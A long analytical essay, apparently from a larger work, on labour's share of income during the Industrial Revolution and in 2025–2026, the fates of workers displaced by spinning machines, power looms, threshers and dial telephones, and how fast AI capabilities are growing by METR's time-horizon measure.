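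The labour share adds all workers' pay together, so it can stay steady while some workers lose heavily, as the hand-loom weavers did. In the same social tables, lower-middle-class families grew from 8.6% of all families in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846, which Crafts treats as a sign that new tasks were making up for displaced ones.

### Allen's model of the pause

Allen's model is still worth understanding even if labour's share fell by less than he thought, because it gives a reason why pay might lag behind output for decades and then catch up. It starts from who saved. Household budgets from the period suggest that workers, on average, saved nothing, so the money for mills, houses and canals came out of profits and rents. Allen estimated how much of each went into investment:

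$$\text{investment} = (0.138 \times \text{land's share} + 0.196 \times \text{capital's share}) \times \text{national income}$$

Capitalists saved about 20p of each pound of profit and landlords about 14p of each pound of rent. How fast the economy could grow therefore depended on who received its income.

In the model, new technology lets each worker do the work of more people. The pace of this improvement rose from 0.4% a year before 1801 to 1.3% a year over the next three decades. Like faster population growth, this increased the amount of equipment the workforce needed, so capital became scarce and its owners could earn more from it. Allen puts the rate of profit at about 10% in the late eighteenth century and above 20% by the middle of the nineteenth.

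Higher profits then paid for more investment, which rose from about 6% of national income in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s and 1840s. Eventually capital grew as fast as the effective workforce, and from then on wages grew with output. Allen points out that faster technical progress shifted income from workers to capitalists, as Marx predicted, but that the capitalists ended the shift by investing part of the extra income.

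All this depends on machines and workers being poor substitutes for each other. Allen estimates that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour was about 0.2 in 1810. One reason it was so low is that much investment went into towns, where each new job needed a certain amount of housing and other building, and builders were already working as cheaply as they could. The other is that most trades had only one way of doing things. In the 1760s English weavers used much the same looms as Indian weavers, although English wages were far higher.

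### How the elasticity affects shares

Economists often study this with a production function whose elasticity is the same at every level of output. If capital and labour each earn what they add to output, the ratio of their shares is

$$\frac{\text{capital's share}}{\text{labour's share}} = \frac{a}{1-a}\left(\frac{K}{AL}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

Here $K$ is the amount of capital, $L$ the number of workers, $A$ how productive each worker is, and $a$ a constant that reflects the importance of capital. When σ is below 1, the exponent is negative and adding capital lowers capital's share of income. When σ is above 1, the exponent is positive and adding capital raises that share. When σ equals 1, the shares stay constant.

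An invented economy with an elasticity of 0.2 goes through the same stages as Allen's Britain. It has no land, a fixed number of workers, and an initial output of 100:

| | Output | Capital's share | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 33% | 67 |
| Workers 10% more productive, same capital | 106 | 42% | 61 |
| Capital also grows by 10% | 110 | 33% | 73 |

In the second row, workers are poorer even though the country is richer. Their pay recovers only when investment catches up, by which point it has risen by 10%, the same as output.

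A haulage firm with ten lorries and ten drivers shows why. If it buys an eleventh lorry, that lorry earns almost nothing until the firm hires someone to drive it, so an eleventh driver would then be worth a lot. If the lorries drove themselves, the eleventh would earn about as much as the tenth, and the firm could keep buying more.

The next table doubles the amount of capital in an economy where capital starts with a third of income, and changes only the elasticity:

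| Elasticity | Capital's share afterwards | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3% | +10% | +60% |
| 0.5 | 20% | +20% | +44% |
| 1 | 33% | +26% | +26% |
| 2 | 41% | +30% | +14% |

Wages rise in every row, so pay can rise even when labour's share falls. Workers get most of the gains when the elasticity is low, and owners get most of them when it is high. With an elasticity of 2 and ten times the capital, capital's share would reach 61%.

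Allen had three inputs, labour, capital and land, and this function would have forced every pair of them to have the same elasticity. He instead used the translog, a more flexible function that lets the elasticity differ between pairs and lets all three income shares change.

In this model, the pause ended because growth still needed workers. Capitalists could not profit for long from more mills and houses without more people to fill them, so investment pushed wages up. If the elasticity had been 2, wages would still have risen as capital accumulated, but more slowly than output, so labour's share would have kept falling. The recovery after 1840 is therefore a guide to the effects of other technologies only if people remain as necessary as they were then, and a machine able to replace them in every task would make them less necessary.

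The evidence for the model is weaker than its close fit suggests. Allen chose the numbers in his production function so that labour's share would be 68% in 1770 and 58% in 1860, and his low elasticity of 0.2 follows from those choices rather than from direct measurement. If labour's share hardly fell, as Crafts believes, that estimate loses much of its support.

The link from profits to investment also looks weaker with the revised shares. Using Allen's own shares, his savings formula gives investment of 7.6% of income in 1800 and 9.3% in 1840. Using Crafts's shares for 1840, it gives 7.3%, slightly less than in 1800, although actual investment rose. This comparison is a little unfair to Allen, because he fitted the formula to his own shares, and fitting it to Crafts's would have produced different savings rates.

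In the model's favour, it reproduced the timing of the pause even though Allen fixed the shares only at the start and end of the period. It also roughly matches the years from 1860 to 1913, which he did not use to set its shares, though with larger errors. He adds that it works almost as well when refitted to Clark's more optimistic wages.

Even on Crafts's figures, British employers were adding machines very quickly without needing less labour overall for each pound of output. From 1830 to 1860 capital grew by 2.9% a year and the workforce by 1.3%, so each worker had about 60% more capital by the end. Labour's share of income was still around 60%.

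### The American and British shares since 1947

Allen estimates that labour's share rose after the middle of the nineteenth century, returned to its late eighteenth-century level around 1900, and fell again in the decade before the First World War.

A quarterly series measures labour's share of income in US businesses outside farming. The share was 65% in the early 1950s (Indeed Hiring Lab), peaked at 66.2% at the end of 1960 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*), and was still 63.9% in early 2000 (Popular Information, *A new low for American workers*). It had slipped by only a point or two in half a century that included the mainframe, the personal computer and the factory robot. This is fair evidence for the optimists' claim that pay keeps up.

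The fall in labour's share since 2000 is much harder to reconcile with optimism. The share has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, so most of the fall happened more than ten years before ChatGPT, and AI cannot have caused that part. Gulf Daily News lists the usual causes as weaker unions, the move of well-paid factory work overseas, and automation.

The outlook for labour's share depends on why it fell. Economists disagree about the cause, partly because they disagree about the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Allen cites estimates for twentieth-century America that range from 0.2 to 1. If the elasticity is below 1, cheap and plentiful capital should have raised labour's share, so something else must have lowered it. Labour's share could have fallen because machines took over tasks without enough new ones appearing, or because firms had the power to raise their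 prices. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, whom Crafts cites, instead argue that firms replaced workers with cheaper capital, which would explain the fall only if the elasticity is above 1.

The Economics Observatory, a British website on which economists explain their research, puts the UK labour share at about 56% in 1981, under 50% in 1996 and 54% in 2022. The low point came after the Thatcher years, when unions lost much of their power, and the share had recovered by 2002. Britain had the same technology as America, so if technology alone set the labour share, Britain's should also have fallen after 2000.

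Labour's share held up in Britain, but this is not much comfort to workers there because there was very little growth to share. The median worker's real wage rose by more than 27% between 1992 and 2007, but by only 12% in the next 15 years. Between 1981 and 2022, average pay and benefits rose to 1.84 times their initial level after inflation, while the median wage rose to 1.69 times. Part of the difference arises because the wage figure leaves out pensions and other benefits, and part because high earners did better. Since high earners' pay is also labour income, labour's share can stay stable while inequality among workers grows.

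Humphries and Weisdorf estimate that labour's share in England was over 80% in the late sixteenth century, fell to less than 60% in early industrialisation, and recovered to 65% by the end of the Industrial Revolution. They suggest that the recent American decline, from 65% to 60% in the figures they had, is also a temporary effect of labour-saving technology. Their history hardly guarantees a recovery, because the English decline lasted about two centuries and was only partly reversed. The American share has fallen a good deal further since they wrote.

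### What counts as labour income

Some of the decline could come from how statisticians divide income between labour and capital. The Economics Observatory warns that the labour share is hard to measure precisely, and three choices matter most.

Rising rents can reduce labour's share of national income even if firms pay the same wages. National income includes the rent that homeowners would pay if they were tenants, and all of it counts as income from capital. Suppose that businesses produce $100 and pay $60 of it in wages, and that this rent is $10. Labour's share is 60 out of 110, or 55%. If the rent doubles while output and wages stay the same, the share drops to 50%.

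Self-employed people's income is harder to divide, because a plumber's income is partly a wage and partly a return on the van and the business. For the American series, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) assumes that the self-employed earn the same hourly pay as employees in the same sector. If a plumber makes $100,000 in 2,000 hours while employees earn $30 an hour, $60,000 counts as labour income and $40,000 as capital income, though most of that $40,000 may be pay for skill. Owners can also shift income from labour to capital by taking their pay as profit when that saves tax.

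In Britain in 1856, wages and salaries came to 50.4% of national income. Adding an estimate for the work of the self-employed raised labour's share to 57.8%. The difference is slightly larger than the whole fall in labour's share that Allen found between 1800 and 1840.

Labour's share is higher when statisticians subtract depreciation from value added. In the bakery example, wages took £152 of £300 of value added, or 51%. If the oven and the building lose £30 of value a day, only £270 is available to share out, and labour gets 56% of it. Computers and software go out of date much faster than buildings, so as firms buy more of them, the usual measure of labour's share, which ignores depreciation, can fall without owners being better off.

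None of these seems able to explain away the American decline. The quarterly series leaves out owner-occupied housing. If depreciation took 15% of business output in 2000, when labour's share was 63.9%, workers received 75% of the rest. For them still to receive 75% of the rest with a share of 53%, depreciation would have to double to about 30% of output, which is not plausible. The treatment of the self-employed could account for more, particularly if owners relabelled their pay, but another official measure, which does not count their income as pay, has also fallen. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), employees' pay and benefits were below half of gross domestic income, and 2026 was on course to be the only year since 1929 in which that happened.

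### The figures for 2025 and 2026

Labour's share in the United States has set several record lows in a row, but small movements between quarters mean little because the Bureau of Labor Statistics keeps revising the figures. In January, Fortune (2026) reported a record low of 53.8% for the third quarter of 2025. In June, Scheid (2026) reported a record low of 54.1% for early 2026, so the Bureau must have raised the older figure in between. It later cut the 54.1% to 53.7%. The Bureau then reported 52.8% for the second quarter. Its 53.0% for the third quarter was also the lowest on record, so it must have revised the second-quarter figure upwards.

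The fall over a full year is larger than these revisions. The Bureau's August release, which covers all private business including farms, gives all the figures for the formula. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose by 3.6% and the price of what businesses produced rose by 4.7%, so the product wage fell by about 1%. Output per hour rose by 2.1%. Dividing the change in the product wage by the change in output per hour gives a fall of about 3% in labour's share, or more than 1.5 percentage points.

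Consumer prices rose a little less than businesses' own prices, and hourly pay adjusted for consumer prices fell by only 0.2%. But both the consumption wage (pay adjusted for consumer prices) and the product wage (pay adjusted for businesses' own prices) fell while productivity grew. In Britain between 1800 and 1840, the product wage kept up with output per worker and only the consumption wage fell behind. The American economy of 2026 is closer to the popular idea of Engels' pause than Britain's was during the pause.

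The fall in labour's share covers only one year, and an unusual one. Businesses' prices rose at an annual rate of about 7% in the second quarter, and pay often takes time to catch up with a burst of inflation, so some of the lost share may come back. But in the third quarter pay was still growing more slowly than productivity. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that labour costs per unit of output fell at an annual rate of 0.7%.

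These figures show two of the signs that The Economist said would change its mind about AI and jobs. Real wages are weak, and profits per unit of output at American companies outside finance rose by 17.8% in the year to the second quarter. The sign that would point most clearly to AI, growth above its old range, is absent. Business productivity has grown by 2.1% a year since late 2019, the same as its average since 1947.

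## What happened to workers whose jobs were mechanised

Occupational counts and labour's share describe the workforce as a whole, so neither can show what happened to the people whose work machines took over. Between 1920 and 1930, for instance, American telephone companies replaced operators with automatic switching in one city after another, and some women lost their jobs. The census totals don't show those losses, because the telephone network was growing so fast that the number of operators in the industry still rose, from about 135,000 to 182,000.

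Total employment in an occupation can also fall without anyone being dismissed. Up to 40% of operators left every year, and at that rate an exchange with 100 operators that stopped hiring would have had 36 after two years. The loss would have fallen on young women who were never hired. Averages can hide losses too. Allen (2017) argues that many British workers' incomes fell as machines destroyed handicraft trades, even though the average wage was slowly rising.

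Researchers can follow individuals over time by linking their entries in successive censuses. They usually match people by name, birthplace and year of birth, which works badly for women because their surnames changed when they married. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) solved this problem with family trees from the genealogy website FamilySearch, where users attach census entries to their own ancestors.

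The evidence on Britain's spinners, weavers and farm labourers is cruder. It consists of records of pay by trade, parish surveys and newspaper reports, which show what happened to groups and places but rarely to individuals over time.

### Hand spinners

Around 1770, spinning wool, cotton or flax at home was probably the largest occupation in Britain outside farming. Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, estimates that it employed about 700,000 people, or 8% of the population, nearly all women and the rest children. *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution*, an earlier working paper, estimates that it employed up to a fifth of all women and children. Women could spin between other jobs and relied on it most in the months when farms had no work for them.

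Machines made most of the labour of spinning cotton unnecessary within a generation. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours in the early 1700s, 2,000 hours on the machines of 1780, and 300 hours by about 1795, according to figures cited in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). Wool and flax spinning was mechanised later.

No national unemployment statistics exist for the period, so Schneider compared surveys. The writer Arthur Young toured England around 1770 and found spinning in more than half the places he described. In 1797 Frederick Eden, who studied the poor, found work scarce in only a handful of places. In 1834 a government commission on poor relief published replies from 1,563 parishes. About 34% reported little or irregular work for women, 19% reported seasonal work, and 14% reported no work for women, with some parishes counted in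 both of the first two groups.

Of the places that appear in both Young's books and the 1834 survey, more than 40% had spinning around 1770, and none reported any in the 1830s. Only one was short of women's work in Young's time, but half were by the 1830s. The population had also grown quickly and farming had changed, so the loss of spinning may not explain every shortage. But several parishes blamed the loss of spinning without being prompted by the commission.

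Historians have often treated the spinners' loss as brief. J. L. and Barbara Hammond, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, wrote that expanding trade soon absorbed displaced spinners, especially into weaving. Many spinners did become weavers, because turning the cheap new yarn into cloth took more workers. But Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, puts the number of weavers at close to a quarter of a million at the trade's peak. Even if all of them had been former spinners, about 450,000 displaced spinners would still have needed other work. The textile factories had too few jobs for them. In 1851 the factories employed less than 1% of the population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

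The usual job counts miss what happened to hand spinners. The Deloitte series for England and Wales begins in 1871, a century after the machines arrived, and few spinners had a single formal occupation to record. Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, point out that the hand-loom weaver became a tragic hero of British economic history while the spinner dropped out of it. Schneider thinks the end of spinning was probably an important reason women's paid employment in Britain did not return to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s. If so, the spinners' daughters and granddaughters lost work as well. Some scholars have argued instead that women left paid work because they preferred to keep house.

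### Hand-loom weavers

The cheap yarn that ruined spinners made weavers prosperous for a while. Weaving was easy to learn, and people could do it at home with little equipment. In 1768 a Manchester weaver earned about as much as a building labourer, but from the late 1790s weavers earned more than labourers for about twenty years.

A manufacturer supplied the yarn, collected the finished cloth and paid the weaver by the piece. Allen therefore calculates weavers' earnings as what was left after the other costs:

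$$\text{weekly income} = (\text{price of a piece} - \text{yarn} - \text{manufacturer's costs and income}) \times \text{pieces per week}$$

A good weaver made about two 29-yard pieces of cloth a week. Suppose, with invented prices, that a piece sold for 300 pence, the yarn cost 120 and the manufacturer kept 60. The weaver got the other 120, or 240 pence a week. If the price of a piece then fell by 20%, to 240 pence, and the other costs stayed the same, the weaver would get only 60 pence a piece, and weekly income would halve to 120 pence.

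Power looms lowered the price of cloth. William Horrocks patented the first commercially successful one in 1803. Allowing for stoppages, it at first passed the shuttle across the cloth only 35 times a minute, compared with 65 for a good hand weaver. But factories could run it for 12 to 14 hours a day, and they paid the women who operated it less than hand weavers earned. A new machine for preparing the yarn also let one weaver and an assistant tend two looms. Power looms had reached 100 passes a minute by 1836 and 200 by 1860.

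According to Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*, hand-loom weavers in the English cotton industry earned an average of 240 pence a week in 1806 and 99 pence in 1820, while cotton factory workers earned about 120 pence throughout. Adjusted for prices, weavers' pay fell to about a quarter of its peak and then kept falling, according to MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*.

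Most weavers stayed in the trade anyway. Their numbers did not start to fall until the 1830s, and they outnumbered factory workers until 1833. Some disliked the factories' discipline and dangerous conditions. Others had nowhere to go, because cotton factories grew too slowly to take many of them before the 1820s, and Lancashire had no other booming industry.

The power loom probably does not explain the whole collapse in weavers' fortunes. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative describes the loom as spreading throughout Britain between 1800 and 1820, but Allen writes that few firms installed it in those decades. The decline began around 1815, when the wars with France ended and the trade was crowded with people who had joined it in the good years. Peace and overcrowding may have started the decline, and the power loom may then have prevented a recovery.

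The economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Acemoglu and Johnson think he based this on spinning, where displaced workers seemed to have found work in weaving, and that the weavers' later distress changed his mind. In 1821 he added a chapter to his main book accepting that machinery could harm workers. If they are right, Ricardo had reasoned as many AI optimists do, expecting the next mechanisation to go well because an earlier one seemed to have, and he abandoned that view within two years.

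### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Before threshing machines, farm labourers earned up to half of their winter income by beating grain with a hand flail to loosen it from the husks. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, but farmers adopted it slowly until after 1810, when it became cheaper and more reliable. A worker threshed about five times as much with a horse-powered machine as with a flail, and about ten times as much with a water-powered one. Women and boys could run the machines, so the men who had swung the flails got no better jobs in return.

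*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) compares parishes using unemployment figures from 1834. It reports winter unemployment of 7.6% where threshing machines had spread and 5.5% elsewhere, with no difference in summer. But its summary statistics put average winter unemployment at 12.8%, so the 7.6% and 5.5% are probably increases from summer to winter. Either way, the difference is about two percentage points.

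In August 1830 labourers in Kent began the Captain Swing riots, which grew to more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting and machine breaking in 45 counties. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of that year. The army put down the unrest, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

Swing riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded threshing machine and in 13.6% of the others. To test whether the machines caused the riots, Caprettini and Voth used differences in soil. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which British farmers grew more often on light soils than on heavy clay. Parishes with light soil had more machines and more riots, but had no more unrest than other parishes before 1830.

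By this method, each additional recorded machine caused about 6.5 more riots, against about 0.4 in a plain comparison of parishes. The 6.5 figure is probably far too high for a single machine, because Caprettini and Voth could find only a fraction of the machines in use. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and newspapers had advertised machines in only 36 of those. If only one machine in nine was recorded across all parishes, the estimate falls to about 0.7 riots per machine.

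In the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing centre, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the more distant half. Caprettini and Voth suggest that labourers near the towns could leave instead of rioting, though they did not track individual labourers to check this. The link was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which labourers used to graze animals.

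Spinning and threshing had both been winter work, so a farm labourer's household could have lost the wife's winter earnings to one machine and the husband's to another within about two generations.

### Telephone operators

In 1920 the telephone company AT&T was the largest employer in the United States. About 4% of young, white, American-born working women were telephone operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Dial telephones let callers connect local calls themselves. AT&T began to recommend them for large cities in 1917, and 60% of its telephones had dials by 1940.

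Each telephone exchange switched to dial in a few minutes, after two or three years of preparation. Larger cities usually switched first, but similar cities could switch years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, and Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, in March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross used these differences to estimate the effects of the change. They found the dates in company records and newspapers and studied about 2,800 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched by 1940. The number of young operators in a city fell by 50% to 80% immediately after the switch.

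They then linked about 27,500 women who were operators in 1920 or 1930 to the next census. This was only about one operator in six, so they gave more weight to the kinds of women whom the family trees tended to miss. They matched many of the operators with other working women of similar age, background and marital status in the same neighbourhood, and estimated the effect of dial telephones as

$$\text{effect} = (\text{operators} - \text{similar women})_{\text{dial cities}} - (\text{operators} - \text{similar women})_{\text{other cities}}$$

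Comparing operators with similar women in the same city removes the effect of anything that hit all of them, such as a local recession. Comparing dial cities with other cities removes anything that affected operators everywhere, such as a habit of leaving the job young. The table shows the estimated effects ten years later, in percentage points:

| Age when first recorded as an operator | Still a telephone operator | In any paid work |
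|---|---|---|
| 16–20 | −5 | −3 to −4 |
| 21–25 | −7 to −8 | −3 |
| 26 and over | −12 to −14 | −7 to −8 |

The effects on paid work are uncertain for the younger women but clear for those over 25. Among these older women, more than half of the lost operator jobs ended in no paid work. Operators who kept working were about ten percentage points more likely to have moved into a lower-paying occupation, and their occupations typically paid about 5% less than they would have otherwise. These figures use the typical pay of each occupation in 1940, so they leave out any cut in a woman's own pay within an occupation.

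The US Women's Bureau surveyed 78 displaced telephone operators in two cities and published the results in 1933. A year after they were displaced, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had jobs in other industries. Many of the women had been unemployed for a time, and many earned less than before.

Women who reached working age after mechanisation did much better than those already working as telephone operators. Mechanisation reduced the share of white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 who were operators by 0.66 percentage points, but the share in work stayed about the same. This estimate is consistent with a full recovery but does not prove one, because the usual margin of error is just wide enough to include a fall in employment as large as the loss of operator jobs.

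The young women found other kinds of work. Among those with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share of typists and secretaries rose by 0.5 points and the share of restaurant workers by 0.8. Women in their early twenties often found secretarial jobs that paid about as well as switchboard work. Teenagers were more likely to take restaurant jobs, and the typical pay of their occupations fell by about 2%.

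Dial telephones do not seem to have created these jobs by making business more productive. Telephone charges usually rose after a city switched to dial, and dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half a year for each telephone. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that some doctors and lawyers had long wanted a stenographer but could not compete with the telephone company for staff. Employment fell after the switch in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, and young women fared worse in manufacturing cities, where most of the jobs went to men.

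### Who lost and who recovered

| Workers | Speed of the change | Who bore the loss | What later entrants found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand spinners | A few decades from about 1770 | Women and children, mostly in villages | Little or irregular work in many parishes in 1834 |
| Hand-loom weavers | Pay more than halved between 1806 and 1820, and numbers fell from the 1830s | Weavers who stayed in the trade | Factory work at about half of weavers' best pay |
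| Hand threshers | About 20 years from 1810 | Farm labourers in winter | Work in towns, if there was one nearby |
| Telephone operators | Minutes in each exchange, decades across the country | Mainly women over 25 | Office and restaurant work |

Workers already in a trade when it was mechanised bore most of the loss, and employment recovered mainly because younger people went into other work. Telephone operators are the clearest example. Linked census records from late nineteenth-century America show a similar split by age. As factories needed fewer middle-skilled workers, more of these workers moved into less skilled occupations. Older workers were more likely to end up in unskilled physical labour, while younger ones led the move into growing occupations.

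The spinners fit the pattern badly, because many parishes still had little work for women some sixty years after the machines arrived. Spinning had employed 8% of the British population, whereas operators were about 2% of American working women. The generations after the operators also entered a labour market where demand for office workers was already rising. The share of American working women outside farming who had white-collar jobs rose from about 20% in 1900 to nearly 50% in 1950. An occupation can disappear with little harm to later generations if it is small and other employers are hiring, but neither condition held for spinning.

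### Bargaining power or demand for labour

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers gain from a machine if it leads to enough new tasks or new hiring elsewhere, and if they also have the power to claim a share of the proceeds. Early nineteenth-century British workers had little power. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively. In August 1819 troops broke up a crowd of perhaps 60,000 people who had gathered in Manchester to demand political reform, killing up to 18. Factories also let owners decide who used the machines, for how long and in what conditions.

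The best evidence for this argument is the factory workers' pay, which stayed at about 120 pence a week for decades, while power looms became almost three times as fast between 1803 and 1836. But faster looms also made cloth cheaper, so some of the gain went to customers, and we cannot tell from the flat wage alone how much the owners kept.

Changes in demand explain the weavers' story better than their lack of political and bargaining power does. In 1806 hand-loom weavers earned twice as much as factory workers, and by 1820 they earned less. They had no vote and no right to bargain collectively at either date, but manufacturers would no longer pay as much for hand weaving. Allen argues that the weavers' high earnings made it worthwhile to develop the power loom, so more bargaining power might have sped up their decline. Early power looms were slow and unreliable, and could pay for themselves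 only by saving expensive labour.

The other cases support the same conclusion. Threshing machines caused less unrest near towns that were hiring. American telephone operators had lost their independent unions to company-run ones in the early 1920s, yet the next generation of women found work, except where the Depression had cut demand. On Crafts's figures, British output grew so slowly before 1830 that even powerful unions would have had few gains to claim.

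How much workers suffered depended partly on their political power. Weavers repeatedly asked Parliament for help and got little response, though Parliament could have given them relief without saving their trade. Factory workers needed political influence to win safer conditions and shorter hours, because employers who could easily find staff had little reason to offer either.

If demand decided most of the outcome, later entrants recovered because employers still had work that only people could do. In a private letter of June 1821, Ricardo recognised that if machinery could do all the work that labour did, "there would be no demand for labor".

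## How fast past changes came, and how fast AI is coming

When a machine took over a trade, people who had not yet started work usually recovered best. The harm therefore depends partly on how fast the machine spreads. If a trade takes forty years to disappear, most of its members can stay in it until they retire while their children learn something else, but if it takes five, most have to find other work in mid-career.

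### Steam, electricity and tractors

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. In 1830 Britain still had only about 165,000 horsepower of steam in use, according to Crafts, or roughly one horsepower for every hundred people. To work out how much steam added to growth in output per worker, Crafts combines the spread of engines with improvements in them:

$$\text{steam's contribution} = \alpha \, g_{\text{engines}} + \phi \, g_{\text{efficiency}}$$

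Here $g_{\text{engines}}$ is the yearly growth in steam engines per worker and $g_{\text{efficiency}}$ is the yearly improvement in their efficiency. The weights are α, the share of national income that went to the owners of steam engines, and φ, the value of steam power relative to national income. In 1830 α was 0.4% and φ was 1.7%, so doubling the number of engines per worker would have raised output per worker by only about 0.3%.

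| Period | Steam's contribution to growth in output per worker (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.31 |

Steam raised output per worker by a total of about 1% over the seventy years before 1830 and about 8% over the twenty years after 1850. Its contribution peaked nearly a century after Watt's patent.

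Cost was the main obstacle to the spread of steam power. Early low-pressure engines burned a lot of coal, and most users did not move to high-pressure engines until the second half of the nineteenth century. Engineers did not understand the science well, and the price of steam power fell far more slowly than the price of computing has in modern times. Much of the economy also had little use for the new machines. Textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13.4% of workers in 1851.

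With electricity, the need to rebuild factories caused more of the delay. Thomas Edison invented his light bulb in 1879, but twenty years later only 3% of American homes had electric lighting. According to Deming and colleagues, manufacturers had electrified only half of the country's factory capacity by the early 1920s. A steam engine drove a whole factory through heavy shafts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts ran. Electric motors let manufacturers spread the machines out along a production line, but this required a new layout and often a new building.

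Productivity grows slowly at first, while firms spend money and time reorganising, and the gains come later. Economists call this pattern a J curve.

Farm machinery also spread slowly. Inventors had built steam-powered threshing machines by the early 1800s, but American farmers began to thresh with steam traction engines only in the 1860s. Those engines raised threshing productivity more than a hundredfold, yet took about half a century to spread. Tractor makers adopted the internal combustion engine in the late 1910s and early 1920s, but farming still employed about 16% of American workers in 1940, and its share did not fall to 3% until 1970. Most other jobs were in towns, so leaving farm work usually meant moving.

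### How fast an occupation can shrink without dismissals

Between 1880 and 1980, farming's share of American employment fell by 20 to 25% a decade on average. As yearly rates, these are

$$1 - 0.80^{1/10} = 2.2\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - 0.75^{1/10} = 2.8\%$$

Suppose careers last 40 years and an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age. One worker in 40, or 2.5%, then retires each year. The occupation can shrink about as fast as farming did if employers stop replacing the people who retire.

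An occupation that halves in five years shrinks by about 13% a year, which is five times the rate of retirement. The table applies the same assumptions to an occupation of 1,000 people:

| Decline | Jobs lost | Retirements in that time | Jobs lost by people in mid-career |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in ten years | 200 | 250 | None, with room for 50 recruits |
| 25% in ten years | 250 | 250 | None, but no recruits |
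| 50% in ten years | 500 | 250 | At least 250 |
| 50% in five years | 500 | 125 | At least 375 |

In the last row, the occupation hired nobody for five years, yet three-quarters of the lost jobs still belonged to people who were not about to retire.

Farming did not follow this arithmetic exactly. Its share of employment fell between 1880 and 1900 while the number of farm workers rose, so farms as a whole did not need to cut workers. The decline also sped up proportionally, since a loss of four percentage points is a tenth of a 40% share but a quarter of a 16% share. Between 1940 and 1970 the share shrank by more than 5% a year. Even if the total workforce was growing by 1.5% a year, the number of farm workers was falling by about 4% a year, which is faster than people retire from an occupation with an even spread of ages. In practice people left farming at all ages. Most of the long decline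 could have happened through fewer people entering farming, but we can't work out from this arithmetic how much of it did.

Occupations can shrink faster than retirement alone would allow because people also quit, as they did at telephone exchanges. But people quit more readily when they have another job to go to, so fewer would quit if similar occupations were shrinking at the same time.

### The pace of AI's capabilities

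METR, an American non-profit organisation that tests AI models, tracks progress with a measure it calls the time horizon. It introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model they fitted a curve that relates the chance of success to $t$, the time a person needs:

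$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b\ln t)}}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ describe how capable the model is and how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of $t$ at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures how much work a task would take a human, though the model itself may finish in minutes.

In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR report, found that by November 2026 the best public models had reached 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. It estimates that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold a year. METR (2026) had earlier put the doubling time at about seven months for 2019 to 2025, or growth of about 3.3 times a year.

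If the faster pace held, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, in just under two years. At the older pace it would take about three and a half years. Both periods are short compared with a 40-year career.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. METR acknowledged in January 2026 that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest.

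Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This suggests that METR's curve overstated progress while models were passing through the shorter range. Recent growth is less affected, because difficulty rises fairly steadily with task length beyond 30 minutes.

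METR's tasks are also easier to check than most work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at work that is harder to check, too. On the design task, METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

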